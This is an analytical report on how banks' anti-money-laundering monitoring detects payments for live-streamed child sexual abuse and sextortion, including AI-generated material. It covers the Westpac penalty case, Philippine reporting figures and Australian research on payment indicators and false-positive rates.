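# Using financial crime detection against AI-enabled child exploitation and sextortion

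## How banks watch payments and report suspicion

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers, monitor their transactions, and report activity that looks criminal to the authorities. Lawmakers designed the rules around crimes that earn large sums, such as drug trafficking, fraud and corruption. Since the late 2010s, investigators have also used these reports to find people who pay for the sexual abuse of children and, more recently, people who extort money from children. Both kinds of offender can now use generative AI, and it is unclear how well payment monitoring alone can track them.

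Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of anyone under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows a real child. Live-streamed abuse is the abuse of a child on camera in real time for a remote viewer who pays. Sextortion here means demanding money under threat of publishing sexual images of the victim, real or faked. Some extorters demand more images instead of money, which leaves no payment for a bank to see.

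*Detecting, Disrupting and Investigating Online Child Sexual Exploitation* is the main international account of the money behind these crimes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, published it in March 2025.

### From one payment to the police

Suppose a man in Canada uses a money-transfer app to send the equivalent of 60 euros to a woman abroad late at night, then sends the same sum two nights later. Neither transfer would stand out on its own. But the firm behind the app uses transaction monitoring, which is software that checks payments against fixed rules or scores them with a statistical model. It raises an alert when a payment or a run of payments matches a rule or scores high enough. The rules use indicators, also called red flags, which are features of a payment or customer that raise suspicion when several appear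 together. Firms take many of their indicators from typologies, which are descriptions, shared among authorities and firms, of how money moves in a particular type of crime.

A member of staff has to review each alert, because an alert alone proves nothing. FINTRAC, which receives reports of suspicious transactions in Canada, tells firms to weigh facts (such as dates, amounts or a customer's known conviction), context (what the firm knows of the customer's work, habits and circumstances) and indicators together. Context can either clear a customer or deepen the suspicion. A man sending money to a woman, for example, may be engaged to her or paying his mother-in-law's rent.

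If the firm is still suspicious, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which Canada calls a suspicious transaction report and Australia a suspicious matter report. The report lists names, accounts and amounts, and includes a free-text passage in which the analyst explains the reasons for suspicion. FINTRAC uses small details in this passage, such as nicknames, email addresses, IP addresses and relationships, because they can link one report to another. In the United States, FinCEN (2025) asks firms to include a specific key term in any report they connect with sextortion.

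The report goes to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses these reports, such as FinCEN in the United States, FINTRAC in Canada or AUSTRAC in Australia. An FIU can compare reports from many firms, which no single firm can do. FATF describes a case in which the Indonesian FIU had information about a New Zealander who had sent money to four countries since 2021, apparently for images of child sexual exploitation. The FIU's own database showed that he regularly sent small sums to women in Indonesia. One of them had received about 10,000 euros from men in several countries. His payments led the FIU to a suspected seller, and her account led it to other possible buyers. FATF mentions no conviction, so the link remains a suspicion.

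Police are the last to become involved. FINTRAC assesses every report it receives and can pass intelligence to police within 24 hours when the matter warrants it, such as a threat to national security. This intelligence is only a lead. Canadian officers need verified facts before a court will order a bank to produce records, so they still have to build a case from devices, chat logs and witnesses. Intelligence sharing between countries can also fail. FATF describes a case in which a foreign authority knew of a suspect's payments to live-stream facilitators and sent the intelligence to the suspect's own country with limits on its use. The authority did not lift the limits despite repeated requests, and the suspect went on commissioning abuse for four more years.

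### How much suspicion, how soon, and in secret

The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a US bank to report a transaction when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is an attempt to dodge the reporting rules, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The phrase "has reason to suspect" matters most because the duty covers a bank that had the signs in front of it, even if nobody on its staff became suspicious. The duty applies to transactions of at least $5,000, counting related payments together. For money services businesses, which include money-transfer firms, the eCFR threshold is $2,000.

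Canada sets no minimum amount for suspicious transaction reports. The test for filing one is "reasonable grounds to suspect", which FINTRAC places above a hunch and below "reasonable grounds to believe", the standard police must meet for a court order. A hunch, a feeling without facts, may justify a closer look but not a report. An analyst does not have to verify the facts or prove an offence, but must be able to explain the suspicion well enough that a colleague with similar training would probably agree.

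Reporting deadlines differ more between countries than the tests for suspicion do. A US bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts behind a report, or within 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect. It must also telephone law enforcement at once about violations that need immediate attention. Canadian firms must file "as soon as practicable" after reaching their suspicion. AUSTRAC gives Australian firms three business days, or 24 hours if the suspicion concerns terrorism financing. The Canadian and Australian deadlines run only from when the firm forms its suspicion, so the days an alert spends waiting for review do not count.

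The law limits what banks can reveal about their reports. A US bank may not reveal a SAR, or anything that would show one exists, to the customer concerned, and it must refuse to produce one even under subpoena. Canadian law forbids telling anyone about a report if the intent is to prejudice a criminal investigation, and FINTRAC warns bank staff against unusual questions that might tip the customer off. Since 31 March 2025, Australia's tipping-off offence has depended on whether a disclosure would or could reasonably harm an investigation, according to AUSTRAC.

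A firm can keep its report secret and still help a customer who seems to be a victim. FATF describes a cryptocurrency exchange whose staff talk to customers by phone and online, file a report when they suspect sextortion, and alert safeguarding authorities, who send local police to check on the customer at home. But when a bank reports a customer in error, the customer never finds out and so cannot explain the payment. US law also protects banks from liability for reporting, while failing to report may be illegal, so a compliance officer who is unsure has good reason to file.

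### Why child exploitation fits the rules badly

AML rules are designed for criminals who earn large sums and then have to hide them. FATF puts a single live-stream payment at about 10 to 200 euros and individual sextortion payments at 50 to 1,500 euros. FinCEN puts payments by minors at $10 to $50. At $50 a time, a buyer would have to make a hundred payments through one US bank, $5,000 in total, before the bank had a duty to report him. Banks may report smaller sums voluntarily with the same legal protection, but they have no duty to, so examiners won't ask why they didn't.

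A buyer of abuse also sends his wages out of the bank, whereas a launderer brings criminal earnings into it. FINTRAC notes in *Laundering the proceeds of online child sexual exploitation* (2025) that most perpetrators act for sexual gratification, not financial gain. Yet the Canadian test is about money laundering, so an analyst has to consider how the buyer's clean money becomes criminal proceeds once the seller receives it. The sellers' transactions give analysts little more to go on. According to FATF, sellers mostly turn the payments into cash or bank deposits for daily spending, without the elaborate layering that laundering investigators know how to trace.

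FATF found no reliable estimate of the total proceeds of live-streamed abuse or sextortion of children. Crimes with small or unknown proceeds tend to drop out of national assessments of money-laundering risk. FATF asks governments to weigh the harm to victims as well as the amount of money involved.

Current US policy does little to move in that direction. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had planned to make firms keep records on some cross-border transfers from $250 upwards, but they withdrew the plan in November 2026 and left the threshold at $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). Even the $250 threshold would have exceeded nearly every live-stream payment in FATF's range. In a separate proposal, FinCEN (2026) would let firms concentrate their monitoring on higher-risk activity. It was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026),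 in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The change would help against child exploitation only where firms chose to rank the crime as high-risk, and the sums involved are too small to be a reason to do so. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Treasury to go further and raise the threshold for every report in line with inflation. Single payments already fall far below the thresholds, so this would mainly affect reports on habitual buyers, whose long series of payments add up to $5,000.

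### Whose payments a bank can see

In live-streamed abuse, the person paying is an offender. Buyers usually pay through an online peer-to-peer (P2P) service, which lets individuals send money directly to each other using only a phone number or email address. The facilitator arranges the abuse, takes the payment and sometimes commits the abuse. Detected buyers live mostly in Australia, Europe and North America, and many facilitators live in Southeast Asia, so the buyer's bank and the facilitator's bank each hold half of the record, and the child generally does not appear in it.

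In sextortion, by contrast, the person paying is the victim. A report that starts from the payer's account may therefore name a frightened teenager, and the useful response is a prompt call or visit. The extorter may not appear in the report at all. FinCEN finds that victims often pay a money mule, someone whose account receives and passes on criminal money, knowingly or not. Mules who know what they are doing typically keep about 20 percent. Extorters also force victims who have run out of money to collect payments from other victims, so an account that looks like a criminal's may belong to a child.

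### Where AI comes in

One way AI enters these cases is through the making of abuse material. FINTRAC now counts AI-generated CSAM as a form of online child sexual exploitation and tells firms to look out for payments that refer to sites hosting it. FinCEN finds from the reports it receives that people suspected of creating or buying illicit AI-generated content often pay with cryptocurrency or prepaid cards. A bank cannot tell from a payment whether the images behind it are synthetic. AI may also leave no payment to detect, since someone can make the material for himself and give it away.

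AI can also help run the extortion itself. An extorter used to have to deceive the victim into sending a real image. Since April 2023 the FBI has seen a rise in victims reporting fakes made from ordinary photographs or video, including pictures from their own social media pages. Anyone can now make such a fake with a nudify service, an app or site that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. FATF warned in 2025 that generative AI could write the scripts, find the victims and hold the opening conversations in many languages. The money still has to reach the extorter, but automating the chat could greatly increase the number of small payments that monitoring has to pick out.

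### Three tests and two views

Very different uses of payment data can be compared on three measures. The first is coverage, the share of cases that leave a payment visible to at least one reporting firm. Coverage is lower for sextortion than a list of bank transfers would suggest, because victims send the largest share of ransoms as gift cards, prepaid cards and gaming credit, according to FATF. A bank may see a teenager buy a gift card but not who spends it.

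Precision is the share of flagged customers who are involved in the crime. Alerts or reports about the rest, who have done nothing wrong, are false positives. Small, regular transfers from richer countries to poorer ones can be payments for child exploitation, but migrants also send them to support their families. The notes attached to payments seldom show which it is. One large payment provider told FATF that few of the payments it had linked to child exploitation carried a note, and that only a fraction of those notes would have raised suspicion.

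A report's usefulness also depends on how soon it arrives. A 30-day deadline suits an investigation into a buyer who has been paying for years, but it is too slow for a Dutch case that FATF recounts, in which a boy paid 590 euros to two bank accounts within 63 minutes. In live-streamed abuse, the payment can trigger the act, so blocking a single transfer may prevent an assault that a report a month later would be too late to stop.

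Supporters of monitoring payments say it finds offenders whom nobody reports. Children abused on live streams are often too young to report it or are controlled by relatives, and the stream leaves little or no trace, but the payment record remains.

Sceptics argue that monitoring payments detects little of the crime and casts suspicion on many innocent people. Much abuse involves no payment, and the payments that do occur look like ordinary ones. Even FATF, which favours the method, reports that police detect live-streamed abuse overwhelmingly through intelligence from other countries, though some of that intelligence begins with a payment.

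## Westpac and the small payments to the Philippines

On 20 November 2019 AUSTRAC sued Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, over more than 23 million alleged breaches of AML law. Eleven months later the Federal Court ordered the bank to pay A$1.3 billion, about a fifth of its annual profit. According to AUSTRAC's *Westpac ordered to pay $1.3 billion penalty*, this was the highest civil penalty in Australian history. By then the chief executive had resigned and the chairman had retired (Library of Congress, 2020).

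Very few of the breaches concerned child exploitation. Australian banks must report every international transfer to AUSTRAC within ten business days, whether or not it looks suspicious, and about 19.5 million of the breaches were late reports. Most of those transfers were incoming payments, such as pensions and payments to suppliers, that overseas banks had sent through Westpac in batches. Another 3.5 million breaches were records that the bank had failed to keep. The child exploitation breaches concerned 262 customers. The judge, Beach (2020), recorded in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* that their account activity fitted the indicators of paying for abuse material, and that Westpac admitted it had not monitored these customers properly.

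Nearly all the suspicion in the case came from that small part. Consultants reviewed the late transfers, which led Westpac to file four suspicious matter reports. The bank reported 248 more customers after it applied new rules to its small payments to the Philippines and neighbouring countries and reviewed three years of past ones.

### Warnings before the launch

In August 2016 Westpac launched LitePay, a transfer service that let account holders send up to A$3,000 abroad cheaply, including to the Philippines. LitePay appears throughout the child exploitation allegations in AUSTRAC's *Statement of Claim* (2019). Since 2013 AUSTRAC had been publishing information on the link between frequent small payments to the Philippines and child exploitation. Westpac identified the same risk when it assessed LitePay in May 2016, and concluded that it needed rules to detect such payments on LitePay and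 its other international channels. The bank does not dispute these facts, which come from AUSTRAC's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2020), filed jointly by the two sides. AUSTRAC's *Concise Statement* (2019) also alleges that senior managers were briefed on the risk in June 2016. Around the end of 2016 AUSTRAC sent banks briefs listing the main indicators of payments for live-streamed abuse.

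Westpac built two rules for LitePay's launch, but they did not follow the guidance closely enough. One was designed to flag customers who sent money to several recipients, but it did not check for frequent small payments in a short time. By the end of February 2017 the bank knew that this rule had never raised an alert. In June 2018 Westpac replaced it with a rule to detect customers with no apparent family ties to the Philippines who often sent small sums to several people there within a short period. Westpac's other channels, which carried ordinary international transfers, had no adequate rule of this kind until October 2019, the month before the lawsuit.

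LitePay carried little of the suspect money. Westpac failed to report 2,314 LitePay transfers on time, and only 37 of them belonged to the 262 customers. Over the same years, it sent AUSTRAC about 4,773 reports of other transfers by those customers, all within the deadline. AUSTRAC therefore already had nearly all of these customers' payments in its database. But it receives hundreds of millions of transfer reports a year (396 million in 2023–24; AUSTRAC, 2024), and a report of a A$150 transfer gives it no reason to investigate. The system depends on the bank, which can see the customer's whole account, to flag payments that look wrong.

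### Two years to notice

The table shows five of the twelve customers described individually in the claim. The payment counts are AUSTRAC's allegations, but Westpac admitted when each pattern began and when the bank first reported it.

| Customer | Pattern began | First report | Payments | Total | Payments after Westpac noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2013 | June 2019 | 625 | A$136,000 | 18 |
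| 2 | November 2013 | July 2018 | 991 | A$43,000 | 82 |
| 4 | November 2016 | March 2018 | 340 | A$52,000 | 286 |
| 5 | June 2015 | April 2019 | 225 | A$75,000 | 52 |
| 7 | March 2016 | July 2018 | 207 | A$62,000 | 107 |

Customers 1 to 11 together made about 3,000 payments worth just under A$500,000, or around A$160 each. The median gap between the start of a pattern of payments and the bank's first report was a little over two years, and for Customer 1 it was more than five and a half years. After the lawsuit, Westpac gave its staff 24 hours to report suspected child exploitation, instead of the 72 hours the law allowed. This saves two days once staff suspect exploitation, but the bank had been taking years to reach that point.

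Reporting a customer to AUSTRAC did not stop the payments, because a suspicious matter report leaves the account open unless the bank decides otherwise. Roughly 730 of the 3,000 payments went out after Westpac had first noticed the pattern. Westpac admitted that it should have reviewed each customer's other accounts, watched them more closely and decided whether to restrict or close them.

In June 2019 a Westpac employee who had dealt with Customer 12 in person became suspicious of his payments to the Philippines, which the bank's software should have flagged earlier. Two days later the bank's investigators found that he had a conviction for child exploitation offences. Westpac reported one of his accounts within the following week but did not promptly check the others, and he made nine more small transfers before it closed them in August.

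It is much less certain how many of the 262 were buying abuse. Three had earlier convictions for child exploitation offences, and police had arrested one of those three again by the time of the judgment in October 2020. Westpac had closed the everyday accounts of 12, and the authorities were still assessing others for possible investigation. According to the agreed facts, the payments fitted the published patterns, but an earlier alert would still have needed an investigation to rule out a false positive. No later count of charges against the group has come to light, so the precision of Westpac's new rules remains unknown.

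### What a payment for live-streamed abuse looks like

FATF's 2025 indicators describe the pattern that Westpac's rules should have looked for. The buyer and the facilitator agree a price in a chat beforehand, so the amount tends to be a round number. It may be round in either currency, so an uneven sum in Australian dollars may be exactly 3,000 pesos when it arrives. AUSTRAC tells banks that most such transfers are under A$500. Many people also send round sums to relatives, so the amount alone is not enough to identify these payments.

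The timing of the payments is more informative. Family support often follows payday or the rent due date. A buyer pays for each session, so FATF tells firms to look for transfers at irregular intervals that also cluster on one day or on successive days. Payments late at night or early in the morning can mean the sender is keeping to another time zone's hours. This sign should work better for buyers in Europe or North America than for Australians, since Manila is only two or three hours behind Sydney.

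The recipients can also be a warning sign. Customer 11 made 35 transfers to 13 people in the Philippines in about six months. Someone who supports a family usually pays the same few people, whereas a buyer may deal with several facilitators. FATF also lists as warning signs a large age difference between sender and receiver and the absence of any legitimate connection between them, though a bank has to infer the latter from surnames or the customer's history.

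Payment descriptions such as "school fees", "medical bills" or "uniform" are the hardest feature to interpret, because buyers use them as cover and honest senders use them too. Some of the buyers' descriptions may be true, since facilitators sometimes persuade a regular buyer to pay for other expenses, including medical bills. A description like this means little unless other details don't fit it, as when one customer pays medical bills for seven unrelated households. AUSTRAC suggests comparing descriptions with the customer's other spending, for example on video-capture software or tickets to a high-risk country.

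Suspicious patterns are easier to see in the receiving account. FATF describes accounts that receive similar amounts from several foreign senders at about the same time, with the money withdrawn at once. A sender's bank cannot see this, which is one reason for partnerships such as Australia's Fintel Alliance, where banks and AUSTRAC work together. FATF also lists payments to someone charged with child exploitation, or to a person whom such an offender has also paid. This indicator starts from a known crime, while the others describe behaviour that innocent customers share. Only studies of offenders' payment records can show how often they share it.

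### How payment records led to convictions

*No Bank Left Behind* (2026), by ICMEC Australia, a child protection organisation that works with banks, recounts a case from AUSTRAC's files. Investigators identified a man who was sending money to a known facilitator in the Philippines. His transaction history showed that he had spent more than A$50,000 on abuse material over six years, or about A$700 a month. Border officers and federal police stopped him in May 2023 on his way back from Bali and arrested him over material on his devices. AUSTRAC then supplied further intelligence that supported the prosecution and helped identify other members of the network. In March 2024 he admitted seven charges of child abuse. Rescuers freed two of his victims from a suspected brothel in the Philippines.

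The payments connected him to the facilitator, showed how long he had been buying and pointed to other people. But six years of small transfers had apparently not exposed him before someone looked at the facilitator.

In Norway the lead came from outside the financial system. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports from technology companies, told Norwegian police that a man, whom FATF calls Person A, was suspected of paying for live-streamed abuse in the Philippines. The report gave police grounds to search his phone and computers, where they found chats showing that he had paid to watch the abuse of children under 14. Norway passed details of the facilitators to the Philippine police, who arrested at least five of them and brought several children to safety. Person A was sentenced to 14 years and had to pay two of the victims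 a total of 500,000 kroner, about 42,000 euros. FATF's account of the case does not mention bank records.

Both cases fit FATF's finding that live-streamed abuse comes to light mostly through intelligence from abroad. An arrest in one country gives police a list of the people at the other end of the stream, and they pass the names abroad. Payment records can add many more names. Westpac's Customer 1 is a case where nobody connected the payments to an arrest. In late 2014 he sent money to a person in the Philippines whom police arrested a year later for child trafficking and live-streamed abuse. Westpac had records of the transfers but did not report him until more than three and a half years after the arrest.

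Delay is especially risky with these offenders because Australian police have found that a large proportion of people who pay for live-streamed abuse go on to abuse children in person abroad. Account records showed that at least six of the first eleven Westpac customers had travelled to the Philippines or elsewhere in South East Asia. FATF suggests combining payment intelligence with reports from technology companies so that border officers can stop such travellers or question them when they return.

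### More reports, but how many rescues?

Australian banks were reporting far more suspicious activity by the end of the Westpac case. Byrne (2020) found that suspicious matter reports had risen by 258 percent since mid-2017, and that officials considered some of them comprehensive and others useless. The rise began two years before the Westpac lawsuit, in the year AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank over unreported transactions, so the Westpac penalty cannot have started it. Reports have continued to increase, rising 19 percent from 381,758 in 2023–24 to 452,951 in 2024–25 (AUSTRAC, 2025). These figures cover every kind of crime, and no separate figures for child exploitation were found.

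The Philippines' FIU, the Anti-Money Laundering Council, does publish such counts. The figures for 2019 and early 2020 come from The Philippine Star's *Child porn transactions hit P113 million in 6 months* (2021). Those for 2021 and 2022 come from a council study summarised in BusinessWorld's *AMLC flags P1.5 billion transactions related to online child sex abuse* (2023).

| Period | Reports linked to child exploitation | Value (million pesos) | Average per report (pesos) |
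|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10,627 | 65.8 | 6,200 |
| January to June 2020 | 27,217 | 113.1 | 4,200 |
| 2021 | 68,214 | 996.7 | 14,600 |
| 2022 | 92,200 | 478.3 | 5,200 |

The average for 2022 was worth about 90 euros, well inside FATF's range for a single live-stream payment. The growth in numbers is harder to interpret. Abuse may well have increased during the pandemic. *Legal and institutional responses to the online sexual exploitation of children*, a University of Nottingham study, reports that suspected cases in the Philippines nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2020. But banks' reporting seems to have grown much faster than the crime. The same study shows that financial reports increased sixteenfold, from 369 between mid-March and mid-May 2019 to 5,902 in the same weeks of 2020.

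In *Fighting money laundering and terrorism*, Benjamin Diokno, then governor of the Philippine central bank, thought the increase might be mainly due to a study of online child abuse that the Anti-Money Laundering Council had produced in 2019. This is a likely explanation and fits the figures. The 369 reports from the spring of 2019 were under 4 percent of that year's total, so most of the rise that year came after the spring and before the pandemic. Westpac's count similarly rose from 12 customers to 262 when the bank changed its rules and searched old payments, with no sign that its customers had changed their behaviour.

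Changes in classification can also affect the totals. The Philippine Daily Inquirer reported that child exploitation accounted for 6.55 percent of 1,295,627 suspicious transaction reports between 2021 and mid-2024. That is about 85,000 reports, fewer than the council's earlier figure for 2022 alone, so the two counts must use different data or definitions. In February 2026, Manila Bulletin's *Over half of suspicious money flows linked to child exploitation* gave a far higher share, although the crime made up only 15 percent of the value. In that article's figures, the council classifies sextortion as swindling, so the child exploitation figures leave out some exploitation of children for money.

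It is unknown whether more reports led to more rescues or arrests. No figure has come to light for either country that compares the number of reports with the number of children rescued or people convicted as a result. The Bendigo Advertiser's *Weapons network flagged by money watchdog* describes one AUSTRAC-linked investigation that led to the rescue of three children and the arrest of a woman. Such cases show that the reports can work, but even a hundred of them would be little evidence of what the almost 310,000 other reports made that year, across all crimes, achieved.

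Banks also need the missing figure. Another Nottingham study, *Payment methods and investigation of financial transactions*, argues that financial data is not used effectively and that the financial sector should receive feedback. Without feedback, a bank cannot tell whether a rule that flags 248 customers has found 200 offenders or 20, and the threat of a large penalty gives it a strong reason to keep reporting everyone the rule flags.

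## How often the warning signs point at innocent customers

The best evidence on how many innocent people such rules flag comes from the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body. Since 2020 it has published several studies of the payment records of one group of Australians. The first described the group, and another tried to identify its heaviest payers. In 2025, researchers for the first time compared the group with people whom nobody suspected.

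### Starting from 118 arrests

In 2018 the Philippine authorities gave Australian police the names of 118 people they had arrested for facilitating the sexual abuse of children. AUSTRAC searched its records for anyone in Australia who had sent money to them and found 299 people. Another agency matched the 299 against police records and removed the names from the data. In *Australians who view live streaming of child sexual abuse*, Brown, Napier and Smith (2020) discarded duplicates and errors, which left 256 people who had made 2,714 payments to the arrested facilitators.

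The median payment was A$78, and three-quarters were A$170 or less. Eight people made half of all the payments, between 77 and 479 each, while 122 people made only one. A rule that flags repeated payments would miss those 122 unless they were also paying facilitators whom police had not arrested.

Police records would not have helped a bank much either, because 55 percent of the group had no criminal record and only 10 percent had a record of a sexual offence.

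Brown and colleagues also found that payments grew larger and more frequent as people made more of them. The median rose from A$60 over the first ten payments to A$120 over the 41st to 50th, and the average gap between payments fell from 44 days to 17. They see this as possible escalation. But 134 people made a second payment and only 12 made more than 50, so the later figures come from a few heavy payers who may have paid more, and more often, from the start. A bank should be wary of treating a customer's steady small payments as a sign of innocence.

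The researchers could not be sure that every payment bought abuse. Some payments might have been for adult webcam shows, although the Australian Federal Police thought this unlikely because adult performers can take payment themselves. All 256 people were under investigation, but not all had been charged. In these studies, a "buyer" is someone who sent money to a person later arrested for selling abuse.

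### Telling heavy payers from light ones

A year later, Cubitt, Napier and Brown (2021), in *Predicting prolific live streaming of child sexual abuse*, tried to predict which members of the group would pay most often. Of the 207 people with full records, they classed the top tenth as high-volume. These 21 people had each made at least 21 payments. They used a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their votes. They trained it on 70 percent of the 207 people and tested it on the rest.

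The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the target group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other group. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The random forest scored 0.852, compared with 0.607 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The model labelled eight of the 69 people in the test set as heavy payers. It was right about six of them and missed two others. With numbers this small, one different result would move the 75 percent precision by about ten points.

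Payment amounts and the gaps between payments predicted heavy paying better than criminal history did. The researchers suggested that police might look into payments under A$55 sent to the Philippines about a week apart. The A$55 limit is a doubtful guide even in their own sample, because the median payment was A$75 for heavy payers and A$45 for light ones.

Sorting known payers into heavy and light is much easier than finding payers among a bank's customers. Everyone in the sample had sent money to an arrested facilitator, so the people the model wrongly flagged were light payers already under investigation, whereas a bank would wrongly flag people who have done nothing. Heavy payers also made up a tenth of the sample, but buyers are a tiny fraction of any bank's customers. A feature that separates heavy buyers from light ones, such as small weekly payments, may not separate buyers from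 everyone else, since a man might also send his mother-in-law a small amount each week for groceries.

Cubitt and colleagues said in the 2021 study that their findings did not apply to all transactions, and that a study with a control group would be needed before they could be applied that widely. They also warned that false positives could waste police time and cause psychological and social harm to the people wrongly targeted.

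### Buyers compared with other senders

Four years later, the same researchers used a control group in *Financial risk indicators of child sexual abuse live streaming* (Cubitt, Napier and Brown, 2025). They compared 209 people who had paid the arrested facilitators with 10,007 others who had also sent money from Australia to the Philippines between 2006 and 2019. AUSTRAC chose the second group to match the first group's spread of birth years.

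On average, the buyers sent A$113 at a time and A$2,870 in all, while the comparison group sent A$737 at a time and A$16,143 in all. The buyers also made fewer payments, an average of 12 against 29, although the 2021 study might lead a bank to expect more. Frequent payments distinguish heavy buyers from other buyers, but most people who frequently send money to the Philippines are ordinary customers.

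The new model used five facts about each person's payments, plus their age at the first payment. Its AUROC was 0.976. The test set contained 3,065 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Had paid an arrested facilitator | 34 | 29 |
| Comparison group | 10 | 2,992 |

The model found 34 of 63 buyers, or 54 percent, and 34 of its 44 flags were right, a precision of 77 percent. Several percentages printed in the paper are too small. It reports that 0.003 percent of non-buyers were wrongly flagged, but 10 out of 3,002 is 0.33 percent. It also reports an overall error rate of 0.13 percent, but the counts give 1.27 percent. Flagging nobody would have produced an error rate of about 2 percent, so the model improves on that by much less than the paper suggests.

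Some of the ten false flags may be correct, because the comparison group could include buyers whose facilitators police never caught. But the test may also have been easier than a bank's job. The buyers' figures seem to count only their payments to the arrested facilitators, because the highest number of payments by one buyer is 479, the same as in the 2020 study, which counted only those payments. The comparison group's figures cover everything they sent to the Philippines. A bank sees all of a customer's transfers, and a buyer who also supports relatives in the Philippines would look more like other customers.

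The researchers drew seven indicators from the results, to be used together. One is a total of between A$2,000 and A$6,000, and another is fewer than 30 payments. Each of the five Westpac customers listed in the previous section had made more than 200 payments totalling more than A$40,000. If those customers were buyers, both indicators would have made them look less suspicious. The model may be better at finding occasional buyers than the few who pay most often.

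No bank or authority appears to have published the precision of its child exploitation indicators in live use. The 77 percent figure is the only measurement found, and it applies only to a pool in which one person in 49 was a buyer.

### What rarity does to a good rule

A rule that sounds accurate can still flag mostly innocent customers. In an example with invented numbers, a bank has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 buy live-streamed abuse. Its rule catches 80 percent of the buyers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. The bank therefore flags 800 buyers and about 50,000 innocent customers, so only 1.6 percent of the people it flags are buyers.

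Now suppose the bank also requires a second, independent sign, which keeps 60 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 480 buyers and 2,500 innocent customers. Precision rises tenfold, to about 16 percent, but about five out of six flagged customers are still innocent. The second sign also drops 320 buyers whom the first rule had caught. Since the first rule had already missed 200, the bank now misses more than half of the buyers among its customers.

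An AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it does not depend on the ratio of buyers to non-buyers, which strongly affects precision. The next table applies the 2025 model's measured rates (54 percent of buyers caught, 0.33 percent of others wrongly flagged) to pools in which buyers are rarer than in the study. As in the study, everyone in these pools has sent money to the Philippines.

| Buyers in the pool | True flags per million people | False flags per million people | Precision |
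|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 49 (the study) | 11,100 | 3,260 | 77% |
| 1 in 200 | 2,700 | 3,310 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 540 | 3,330 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 | 3,330 | 1.6% |

The false-flag rate is based on only ten people, so the real rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Even so, the table shows why banks should start with customers who send money to places where facilitators work. Leaving out the millions who never do so misses almost no buyers and makes buyers a much larger share of those who remain.

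Nobody has measured what share of customers are buyers. *Examining the ecosystem of live streamed child sexual abuse* (Brown, 2026), a review of 63 studies, found few estimates, but it cites a survey in which 1.8 percent of men had had sexually explicit webcam interactions with children. If 1.8 percent of the men among the bank's 10 million customers were buyers, there would be about 90,000 buyers, and 59 percent of the customers flagged by the rule in the illustration would be buyers. The survey figure covers webcam contact in general, so it probably overstates the number who pay through a bank. Still, the rule could be nearly useless or fairly good depending on the true share of buyers, so the illustration's 1.6 percent should not be treated as a forecast.

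### The industry's 90 to 95 percent

People who work in anti-money-laundering compliance often say that 90 to 95 percent of monitoring alerts are false positives. Keith Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software company DataVisor, attributes the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC but doesn't give the report's title or year. No PwC count that could have produced the figure has been found, so it is unclear which banks the figure covers or how it was measured.

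In a diagram of the monitoring process, PwC (2019) treats an alert as a false positive when an analyst considers it not suspicious and closes it. A false positive rate defined this way measures analysts' decisions rather than customers' innocence. An analyst may close an alert about a real offender or report an innocent person.

The most careful estimate found has a lower minimum than the others. Redhead's *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), which draws on published material and 63 interviews with specialists, puts the false positive rate at roughly 70 to 95 percent. Between 2 and 10 percent of alerts became reports to the authorities, and police found less than 10 percent of those reports immediately useful. So of 1,000 alerts, between 20 and 100 become reports, and fewer than ten of those are immediately useful to police. Redhead, who used to run strategic intelligence at the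 bank HSBC, calls the data difficult to collate and the picture "dismal". The problem appears to persist, as British firms were still reporting high volumes of false positives and backlogs of alerts in PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024).

These figures cover every kind of financial crime, and child exploitation alerts could do better or worse. A report may also become useful later. Police may have little use for a five-year-old report about small transfers to Manila until they arrest the person who received them.

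Redhead thinks part of the cause is that each bank looks for criminal patterns only in its own data. A bank can notice that a customer has changed his habits more easily than it can recognise a crime from half of the transactions. Looking for changed habits may not help much with live-streamed abuse, because a man who has been paying facilitators since he opened the account will show no change.

### Whose payments look the same

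Migrants sending money home are the largest group at risk of a false alert, though perhaps not the most likely to get one. In the 2025 study, the comparison group's average payment was more than six times the buyers'. A few very large transfers, including one of A$211,016, raised that average, so the typical sender probably sent much less. Still, someone who sends home A$700 a month would not look much like a buyer. A rule that flags small, irregular payments would most affect migrants who can spare only A$50 or A$100 at a time, or who send money whenever a relative asks.

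Men with partners abroad match the pattern more closely. FINTRAC's indicators describe a man, usually over 40, who often sends small sums late in the evening to a younger woman with no apparent family connection to him. They also include flights and hotels close to the time of a transfer, and purchases of jewellery or clothes in the country concerned. Nearly all of this would also describe a Canadian engaged to a woman in Cebu. FATF's warning signs include the payment description "girlfriend" and purchases on dating platforms.

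People who buy or sell legal adult content can also match the warning signs. Both organisations list spending on legal adult entertainment, and FATF adds payments to webcam sites and high volumes of payments to OnlyFans, a subscription site that many adult performers use. Performers can look like facilitators because their accounts can also receive payments of similar size from several foreign senders. FATF's other signs of a facilitator include buying video-capture software and paying for premium features on social media. An adult webcam performer in Manila with regular customers in Sydney and Toronto might do all of this lawfully.

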